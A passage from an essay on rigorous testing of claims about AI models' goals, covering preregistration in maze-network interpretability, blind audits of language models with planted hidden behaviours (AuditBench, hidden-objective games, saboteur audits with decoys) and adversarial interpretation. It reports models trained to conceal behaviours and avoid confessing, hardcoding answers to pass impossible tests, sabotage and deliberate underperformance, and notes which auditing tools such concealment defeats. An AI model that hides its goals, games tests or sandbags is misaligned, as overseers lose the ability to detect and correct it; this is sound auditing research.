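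Interpreters can publicly commit to sharing their results whatever they find, as TurnTrout did, which is the closest thing they have to a journal's promise to publish either way. The commitment is easy to make, but only the researcher can enforce it.

### Registration in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on preregistration in 2020. In interpretability, Chen registered a test of label scores in 2026 and Mahale registered his multiverse of circuits the same year, but neither was testing a claim about a goal.

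Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

By one proposed standard, a falsifiable claim about a model's inner workings needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Preregistration can supply the criteria, but it can't make the unit stable. If an interpreter registers a test of feature 12,000 in a dictionary that would have come out differently with another random seed, the unit she is testing is still arbitrary.

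Lee and colleagues also give an example of what a plan needs to predict. Suppose that every doctor in a translation system's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and every training example fits both. If an interpreter registers "doctor" and then tests it on more sentences of the same kind, her prediction will come true whichever reading is right. To tell them apart, she needs to predict how the neuron responds to a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job.

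### If nobody knows the right layer beforehand

Many interpreters would object that registration requires knowledge they don't have. Nobody could have registered a test of channel 55 before somebody had found it. Peli Grietzer, a member of the maze team, found it by looking through the channels the cheese vector affected. The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried. A team that had to justify every step in advance might have found neither the vector nor the channel.

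The objection holds for discovery, but a researcher can explore freely and then test what she found on something she hasn't looked at. She can also register a rule for choosing the layer rather than the layer itself, such as taking whichever layer gives the best probe on one set of mazes.

Turner did something like this with the cheese vector. The team had studied only one of the fifteen maze networks, the 5×5 one, and Turner avoided seeing results from the other fourteen. He registered an 80% credence that subtracting the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously work" on at least seven of them, then ran the same code on each.

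By his account it worked on twelve, though less cleanly on the 14×14 network. The 2×2 network was ambiguous because its mouse rarely went towards the cheese. The 1×1 network was trained with the cheese always in the corner square, so its mouse learned to go there and never made a detour for cheese. Turner says the method works "vacuously" on that one. Even without those two, the prediction held with five networks to spare.

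This is good evidence that the method's success was not a fluke of one network. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had judged the results and if Turner had set a numerical threshold for "work", which he defined as a substantial drop in the number of squares where the mouse tends towards the cheese. The result also confirms a claim about a technique rather than a goal, because subtracting the vector should work just as well on all twelve networks if it only stops the mouse from seeing the cheese.

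The conclusions a researcher can draw from a confirmatory test depend on what they held back. Testing on new mazes guards against results that held by chance on the old ones. Testing with a second dictionary, trained with another seed, guards against results that depend on quirks of the first. Testing another network shows whether the finding is typical of networks with similar training.

### When only one model matters

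A developer can't find out what goals its newest model has by studying a different model. Suppose, for example, that an interpreter finds evidence of cheese-seeking in the 5×5 maze network and tries to confirm it on the 1×1 network. She will fail because that mouse ignores the cheese. But her failure isn't evidence against her first reading, because the two networks learned different things.

With a single model, she can still hold back prompts, situations and dictionary seeds, but these run out. Once she has seen how the model behaves in the held-back situations, she can't use them to test a revised claim, and situations that clearly distinguish two goals may be scarce. Mazes are easy to generate, but a realistic situation in which a coding agent could gain from deceiving its user takes much more work.

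She could also have the developer retrain the model with another seed, which was feasible for the 3.5-million-parameter maze networks. Retraining a frontier model would be enormously expensive, and the second model might not have the same goals.

### One path, and who has already walked it

A preregistered plan commits researchers to one of many possible analyses, and it may be a poor one. Two teams could have preregistered the maze study with different success metrics, followed their plans, and still disagreed about how strong the evidence for the cheese channels was. Mahale's preregistered comparison with random circuits was misleading until he accounted for circuit size.

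The specimen has a weakness of this kind. If the swap mattered in the near mazes but not in the far ones, the authors would report that the mouse has both goals. But a mouse that wants only cheese would give the same result if the later layers lost information about distant cheese. This could happen because each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. The labelling rule would establish that the channels register distant cheese, but not that the later layers use that information.

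A critic could at least point this out before the test was run, and the authors could then add an experiment to address it. The authors could also register several defensible analyses and commit to reporting all of them, which combines preregistration with a multiverse analysis.

Private inspection is harder to deal with. A psychologist can't analyse the answers of people she hasn't recruited yet, so the date on her plan shows that she wrote it before she had the data. An interpreter can run a network as soon as she has a copy of its weights. She could try 540 analyses in private, pick the one that shows the goal she expected, and then file a plan for it. The date would be accurate, and the plan would look the same as one written before she had run any analyses.

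A reader who trusted the date would be far too confident. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, she would be 80% confident when a free choice among 14 analyses justifies only about 33%.

Requiring new mazes helps if the winning analysis was just lucky on the old ones, but not if it picks up a quirk of the network that looks like a goal, because the quirk will show up in the new mazes too.

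Readers can't verify Turner's claim that he hadn't looked at the other fourteen networks, though there is no particular reason to doubt it, and he volunteered the ambiguous cases. It would be safer if whoever trains the network withheld the weights until the interpreter had filed her plan. That is practical for a new network but too late for any model people can already download.

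## Blind auditing: testing interpreters on models with planted goals

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a behaviour into a model, and another group investigates the model without knowing what that behaviour is. Someone then scores the investigators' answer against the truth. The investigators are given the network itself, whereas withholding its weights would stop them from trying out analyses in private.

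Blind auditing removes the freedom to tune an analysis until it gives a known answer. The researchers who singled out Feature 30277 knew which goal they were looking for. A blind auditor could still run 540 analyses, but she couldn't keep only the ones that matched the answer, because she wouldn't know it.

A blind auditor can still choose her layer, dictionary, baseline and metric, and decide when her evidence is good enough to stop. The audit only penalizes bad choices, since they tend to produce wrong answers. People who aren't blind also have considerable freedom. Whoever plants the behaviour decides what kind of thing there is to find, toolmakers can tune their tools on models whose planted behaviours they already know, and scorers decide how close a guess has to be. The auditor usually knows that there is something to find, so she starts with an expectation.

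### Four human teams

In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, to please reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues later built the Llama copy of this model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder helped teams find it.

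This is good evidence that people can find an unknown goal with help from a model's internals, and the planted objective was closer to a real goal than most planted behaviours. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The dictionary had also been trained on the invented documents describing the biases, which presumably made the relevant features easier to find. A developer auditing its own model could do the same, since it has the training data, but an outside auditor often couldn't.

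Some techniques that worked on that model failed on the Llama copy. Having the original model write the user's next message revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed them in 11.4%. Both techniques almost never revealed the biases in the copy.

A team can't play the same auditing game twice, because it already knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

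### Agents that can play again

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which researchers can restart from the same state as often as they like. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent suspected from the tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

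A single agent solved the four-team game 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. This was legitimate because the agent that combined the findings didn't know the answer either, although running many analyses and keeping the best usually leads to false findings.

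Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. It also acknowledged that it developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the rates may not hold for other models.

Of the two other agents, one built tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and 88% of its runs produced a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and surfaced seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to find them.

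### AuditBench

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

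The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained "transcript" models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained "document" models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document models confessed on about 51% of prompts and transcript models on about 9%.

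To stop this, they trained the models not to confess to the planted behaviour, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to imitate answers with the confession removed. The second method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and it worked better. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gave four models for each of 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

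The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

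| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one manual sampling tool (three configurations) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes a message as if it were the user. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. These are all black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, including honesty steering, read or change activations.

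These rates measure how often the agent identified a behaviour, which is a weaker result than identifying a goal. A secret loyalty to Russia implies a goal the model would pursue in new situations, but growing peppier over a conversation doesn't. The judge compared descriptions, and the agent didn't have to predict anything.

### Where reading the internals helped

White-box tools helped on one of the four kinds of model. On document models with supervised concealment, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored about 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On transcript models with the same concealment, the average was about the same with or without white-box tools. On models trained with KTO to conceal, the average was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with white-box tools.

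The best example is a document model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with two of the automated black-box tools, which do not look inside the model.

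In such runs, the interpreter drew a hypothesis from the internals and then confirmed it by talking to the model. This is a sensible way to use a feature, since the conclusion doesn't rest on the feature's label. But the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an interpreter could establish a goal from internals alone, as she would have to if the model behaved well in every conversation she could think of.

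### The toolmakers knew the answers

The people who built the blind investigator's tools knew which behaviours had been planted. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, using a classifier that was given each planted behaviour to judge whether a tool's output pointed towards it. They tried nine strengths for the steering vectors, eleven thresholds for filtering sparse-autoencoder features and fifteen for the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words. They kept the settings that worked best.

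Blind audits are meant to prevent this kind of tuning, though here it happened one step earlier. The model that opposes AI regulation was among the 12, so the sparse autoencoder's best-known success came from a model on which the team had tuned the tool. The researchers disclose all this, and any bias it introduced should have favoured the white-box tools over plain chat, which makes the tools' poor overall results more convincing.

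### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They separately checked whether a tool's raw output pointed towards the planted behaviour, then looked at why the agent often failed to benefit.

The agent sometimes hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never tried it. An agent with the manual version found only about 15% of the document models' behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed.

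Sometimes the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy. An interpreter who labels features faces the same difficulty, and a better feature dictionary wouldn't remove it.

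Tools could also mislead the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the runs with summaries tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Under honesty steering, models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agents then investigated.

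This accidentally resembles the missing experiment, in which researchers give interpreters a false hint about a model's goal. The false confessions coincided with a lower success rate, but steering also changed other things, and the investigators were language models rather than people. It is still some of the most direct evidence that a suggestion can lead auditors away from a goal they might otherwise have found.

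### One idea, two steering vectors

Later work reversed the benchmark's result on honesty steering. The original vector came from a single pair of answers, one honest and one dishonest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a vector from a new set of contrasting examples and applied it differently. On document models, the agent's success rate was 83–91% with the new method, 35–39% with the original steering tool, and 42–44% without steering.

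That is about as good as automated text completion on the same models (83–87%). The problem in the original benchmark was one way of building the vector, but a reader would have concluded that honesty steering itself makes audits worse. But the new tool's developers could consult the published list of behaviours, so a new set of models would be a better test.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used a black-box method, training an ordinary Llama model to imitate the answers that a model with a planted secret gave to everyday questions. The copy learned the secret more readily than the habit of hiding it. Under the most direct of three prompts, the planted models confessed 22% of the time and the copies 65%. The figure for the copies uses the point in training when each one confessed most.

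They then gave a blind auditor three randomly chosen answers and no list of candidate behaviours. It named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of draws for the copies and 38% for the originals. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data predates AuditBench. A newer model might have been trained on the list of 14 behaviours, so an AI auditor can stop being blind, much as a human team can.

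### What ten guesses are worth

An auditor who has the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random, without examining the model, and include the correct one 10/14, or 71%, of the time. No configuration in AuditBench averaged more than 58%, so if the investigator had the list, it would have done better by guessing this way.

The auditor didn't have the list of possible behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues told it that they had inserted one specific misaligned behaviour, that the behaviour would matter in deployment, and that it might have a trigger or be always on. They also encouraged the auditor to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supported that many. The right baseline is therefore the success rate of ten guesses made without any evidence from the model, which the paper doesn't report.

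That rate might not be negligible. Someone who knows what AI safety researchers worry about could write a stock list that includes flattery, deference to users, self-promotion, emotional attachment and hallucinated citations. Those five would give a success rate of 5/14, or 36%, almost exactly what the agent achieved with chat alone.

The detailed results suggest that the agent was doing more than guessing from a stock list of behaviours. Deference would be on any such list, yet with chat alone the agent identified it in only 17 of 64 runs. It identified concern for animal welfare, a less obvious guess, in 60 of 64. A cleaner check would be to have the agent audit an unmodified Llama, then score its guesses against all 14 behaviours.

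Wrong guesses aren't penalised, so an agent that submits ten different behaviours, one of them correct, counts as fully successful, although a developer reading its report wouldn't know which to believe. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than the absolute success rates, since every configuration allowed ten guesses.

The success metric matters here, as it does in causal tests. The AuditBench judge required a guess to capture the core of the behaviour, whereas the 78% in the imitation study includes guesses that got only the topic right. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used the AuditBench investigator to look for hidden preferences, counted a run as successful only if the final report named the preference itself, such as owls or Fanta. Auditors could preregister such a rule.

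An auditor can also get no credit for a correct observation. When the AuditBench team scanned its transcripts for problems it hadn't planted, it found that many KTO models sometimes wrote a fake reply from the user after their own answer. A mistake in the training data caused this, so the team corrected it, retrained the models and reran every experiment. Before the correction, an auditor who reported the fake replies would have been marked wrong under the answer key.

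### Models with nothing to find

AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor reports a behaviour that isn't there, because every model has a planted behaviour and the auditor knows it. Measuring this would require mixing in harmless models as decoys and letting the auditor report that she found nothing.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden goal and that auditors correctly identify 58% of these goals. If they also report a goal in 5% of harmless models, a reported goal is real about 56% of the time. If they report one in half of harmless models, a reported goal is real only about 11% of the time, even though their success rate is still 58%. This calculation ignores wrong reports about models that do have a goal, which would lower both percentages.

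In a related check, Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy on a harmless model's answers and scored its replies to the most direct prompt against each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, its replies looked like confessions at most 1.5% of the time, but for emotional attachment and self-promotion the rate was up to 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, the copy often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. The ordinary model already gave such answers before the training (9% and 6.5%), so the prompt was mostly responsible. The judge scoring the replies knew the behaviours, so these aren't an auditor's false alarms, but an auditor who took such answers at face value would report a goal that the prompt had produced.

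Some audits have included harmless models as decoys. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine models that might sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two decoys. But the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide their behaviour, and there were only two decoys. An auditor who flags half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 decoys without a mistake.

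In a 2025 game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with decoys, black-box access was not enough to identify the deliberately underperforming models.

Decoys should also be trained similarly to the models with planted goals. If every model with a planted goal was trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 and every decoy is a Llama with no extra training, an auditor can tell them apart by detecting the extra training. A better decoy would be trained on 40,000 documents about a PRISM-4 with no unusual behaviour.

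### Whether planted goals are easier to read

The main objection to these tests is that a goal planted through brief extra training may look different inside a network from one that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among their limitations. Such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so auditors may detect traces of the training rather than the goal.

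Some of the successes in AuditBench seem to depend on how the goals were planted. Automated text completion, which has a model continue raw text, reached 83–87% on document models, which learned their behaviour from text in that form. Its overall average implies only about 31% on transcript models. User sampling exposed the model that is kind to Anthropic researchers because the model, when asked to write as a user, produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A goal that arose in ordinary training would have no set of documents describing it, and the model might not produce such characteristic users.

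Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection more directly by planting the same behaviour in small models with seven different training methods. Each model was given false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the methods until nearly all versions showed the behaviour about equally often, but white-box tools could still read it much more easily in some versions than in others.

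The most realistic method, mixing the behaviour into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced some of the least readable models. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model were usually even harder to read. But the ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the type of model, so subtracting a fixed amount from a success rate would not correct for the effect of planting.

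Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models with planted behaviours had lost some of their general ability, and that this affected how well the tools worked. Across 19 of the models from the previous study, the logit lens revealed more about the behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). An interpreter with a good method may therefore still fail on a damaged model. The 19 models were trained in different ways, which could explain part of the correlation.

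The planted goals used to grade interpreters are also somewhat uncertain, because researchers know what they trained a model to do, but the model may have learned something different. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did not assume that training had worked, and used preregistered criteria to select seven smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models that showed their stated behaviour clearly enough. The doubt is greater for goals, because showing that a model wants high reward takes more than showing that it has the habits that reward models score highly. The planted goal that serves as the correct answer is therefore itself a claim about the model's goals.

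### Known answers without planting

Defenders of planted behaviours reply that no other test has a known answer. If a model's goal wasn't planted, nobody can say whether an auditor has found it. This is a strong argument about goals, but researchers have found ways to get known answers to some narrower questions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that ordinary models already show, rather than planted behaviour, and then edited the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated what a short piece of code does. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

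Thousands of such experiments were used to test interpretability tools. A language model read the original conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate when it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped auditors with planted behaviours. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

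According to Karvonen and colleagues, the difference arises because a planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept that the prompt never mentioned, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

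This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over. But it may apply less to goals than to mistakes about code, because a goal that a model brings to every conversation might, like a planted secret, also show up where the prompt doesn't mention it. The test also excluded steering and patching, because an intervention would nearly amount to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast.

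Kane and colleagues used natural behaviours that other researchers had already documented. Their method trains a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behaviour and measures how quickly the model picks it up. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the level reached with full training, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The earlier search had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two behaviours. Such a search can only confirm that a behaviour is present, not rule it out. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

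Until someone has a comparable answer key for goals, planted goals are useful mainly for finding out which methods fail. If a method can't find a goal that researchers planted in a healthy model, we have little reason to trust it to find one that nobody planted. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may have found traces of the planting.

The maze networks could be used for a small test that doesn't require planting a goal, since nobody intended the mouse to head for the corner. An organiser could train new networks of this kind, give auditors activations from the middle layers but not the mouse's moves, and ask them to predict where each mouse will go when the cheese is somewhere new. The organiser could then run the networks to check the predictions. A network trained with the cheese always in the corner square would serve as a decoy for auditors inclined to find cheese-seeking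 in every network.

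## Adversarial interpretation: rival readings and attempts to break them

A blind audit needs a known correct answer, usually a behaviour that somebody has planted in the model. Without one, researchers can still assign someone to try to prove a reading wrong. A critic can take a single explanation and search for inputs or interventions on which it fails, as interpretability researchers have tried with circuits. Alternatively, two interpreters who attribute different goals to the same model can agree beforehand on an experiment that should favour one of their readings. This second method comes from other sciences, and there seems to be no published example of its use on a model's goal.

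### Swapping whatever the explanation allows

Chan and colleagues described an early version of the first procedure in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If an explanation is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable. A tester swaps all of them at once and checks whether the network still works.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. An interpreter believes that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the two answers, and unit C does nothing useful. If she is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be as good as its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input at all. The full procedure is:

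1. Draw an input at random and work out what each part should compute on it, according to the interpreter.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part she considers important, pick another random input on which that part should compute the same value.
3. For the parts she considers unimportant, take activations from any random input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the important parts, with fresh inputs each time, until nothing is left to replace.
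5. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its usual performance.

The team tried this on a small network that judges whether the brackets in a sequence balance. They used a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with the correct answers shuffled. A broad claim about which parts matter recovered 88% when combined with one detailed claim about how some of those parts work, 84% with another, and 72% with both.

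The team also tested a standard account of how a two-layer language model continues a repeated phrase. The account recovered only 35%. When the team revised it to let information travel along more routes, the figure rose to 86%. Testing should improve explanations in this way, but the example also shows that an interpreter can raise the score by treating more of the model as important, because that permits fewer swaps. An explanation that treated everything as important would score 100%.

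Redwood Research lists other ways a wrong explanation can pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, as the cheese and the corner do in the strictest maze task, the test can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. An explanation can also look too good because it omits a part that normally suppresses another. As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever doing so changes the score most.

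Mini and colleagues used a simple form of causal scrubbing when they swapped activations between mazes. As a control, they swapped the activations of eleven randomly chosen channels. This changed the mouse's action probabilities by 0.54% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, slightly less than when it was in the same place in both. The control helps their case a little, because they found no sign that these channels carry the cheese's position, unlike the cheese channels.

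Few people have adopted the method. In a comment under the original article a few months after the research, a team member admitted being wrong to think the percentages were easy to interpret, and proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps people do things, such as construct inputs that make the network fail. In a separate review, a team member wrote that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and that others had little incentive to use a method that "makes your explanations look bad". A commenter replied to the review with a list of later uses, mostly on toy models.

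### The worst inputs

An average can hide the inputs on which an explanation fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits performed worst. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit.

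| What the circuit does | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Names the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Gives a later year than the one in the prompt | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit for names did worst on sentences in which someone gives a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suspect that parts outside the circuit are inactive until such an object appears. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement activations came from the same prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" although the function being described had no such parameter. The circuit for years did better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

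Some of this divergence depends on the choice of replacement prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts more freely than earlier work had, so in the name task the object and the place could change along with the names. They noticed the romantic pattern by looking at the worst cases, so it is a hypothesis to test on new sentences. They offer further evidence for it, but their dataset contains only eight objects.

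*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) followed with formal statistical tests of six published circuits. They check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has superfluous parts. The Python circuit passed the test for superfluous parts, although "file" had broken it in the worst-case search. Both results can hold because a circuit with no superfluous parts may still lack necessary ones, but reporting only that the circuit passed a test would mislead readers.

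### Two theories of consciousness

The second procedure has a well-known precedent in neuroscience. According to integrated information theory, the areas at the back of the brain are enough for conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading part. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, known as the Cogitate Consortium, tested the two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The team was neutral between the theories, but the paper also lists the leading proponent of each, Giulio Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, as authors.

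Both camps and the consortium preregistered the design, the predictions on which the theories differ, and what each outcome would mean. The team then showed clearly visible images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and electrodes inside it. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did, while workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

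Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but areas there did not stay synchronised with each other, which the theory also required. The team could read some of what people saw from frontal areas, which fits workspace theory, but not everything the theory implied they could, and the second burst of activity was mostly missing.

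Neither camp gave up its theory. The supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed, but they weighed this against two successes and concluded that the results corroborated their overall claim about the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues took the failure more seriously, because it contradicts the idea that the connections within a network specify what a person experiences. The two camps had agreed on what each result would mean, but that didn't settle how much each prediction should count towards the theory as a whole.

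Bets are easier to settle. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers about whether science would by then have found the seat of consciousness in the brain.

### The case for the cheese and the case for the corner

Nobody has held such a contest over the maze network, but Mini and colleagues published enough for both sides to prepare.

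An advocate of "it seeks cheese" can start with the 71% of runs in which the mouse reaches the cheese. Her best explanation for the other runs is that the network sometimes fails to register distant cheese, so the mouse heads for the corner because the cheese used to be there. The corner would then be a place to look for cheese and not a goal. She can add that in mazes the paper illustrates, the mouse heads for the top right but stops short of the corner. A cheese vector made in one maze also works in another only if the cheese lies within about two squares of its original position, and a mouse that cared only about the corner would have no obvious use for such a precise record of where the cheese is.

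An advocate of "it seeks the corner" can point out that the mouse tends towards the top right even when the maze has no cheese, and that opening a path to the extreme top right strengthens this tendency. When the team swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. To explain the 71%, the advocate can say that the cheese was always near the corner during training, so the network learned to treat cheese as a sign that the corner was nearby.

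If so, cheese should attract the mouse most when it is close to the corner, and it does. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most of the three distances in Mini and colleagues' regression. Leaving it out cuts accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its effect also has the same direction in all thirteen networks they compared.

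Neither reading easily fits the results of the interventions. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more drawn to cheese, and subtracting a similar "top-right vector" did not make it less drawn to the corner. Adding the top-right vector did draw it towards the corner. In one example, the team added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, and both effects appeared. This is some evidence against the idea that cheese is just a sign of the corner, since removing the sign should have weakened the pull towards the corner.

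### An experiment that both could accept

The contest needs situations in which the two goals lead to different moves. Some obvious candidates don't qualify.

| Situation | If the mouse seeks cheese | If the mouse seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| There is no cheese | It goes to the top right, where cheese used to be | It goes to the top right |
| The cheese is in a dead end, one step from the decision square and away from the corner | It turns into the dead end | It walks past |
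| There is no cheese, but the cheese channels hold activations from the maze above | It turns into the dead end | It walks past |
| The cheese is a fixed distance from the decision square, but its distance from the corner varies | It turns towards the cheese equally often | It turns towards the cheese more often near the corner |

The first test is useless because both sides expect the same move. Waiting to see whether the mouse leaves the empty corner and searches elsewhere wouldn't help, since the network chooses each move from the current image and the mouse can't remember where it has already looked. The cheese advocate would be right to reject this test, and it's much better to reject it before anyone has run it.

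If the mouse misses the cheese in the second test, poor eyesight can't be the reason, because the cheese is right beside it. The third test checks whether the network's own record of the cheese is enough to move the mouse. It would fail if the mouse also needs the other cheese-seeking machinery that the team suspects exists. The fourth test is the corner advocate's best chance. Existing data suggest that the cheese side would do well on the second test and the corner side on the fourth, roughly as happened with the two theories of consciousness.

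### A reading that can't lose

A third interpreter could say that the mouse has both goals. Unless she specifies beforehand when each goal takes precedence, she can claim either move in the dead-end test as a success.

She can make the contest fair by fixing the weights first. The regression already contains some. With the three distances, the log-odds that the mouse goes for the cheese are

1.355 − 1.405*a* − 0.577*b* − 0.516*c*

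Here *a* is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, *b* is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *c* is the straight-line distance between those two. Judging by the size of the numbers, each distance seems to be measured in standard deviations from its average. If so, the mouse should go for the cheese 79% of the time when all three distances are average, and 19% of the time when the cheese is two standard deviations further from the corner and the other two distances are unchanged.

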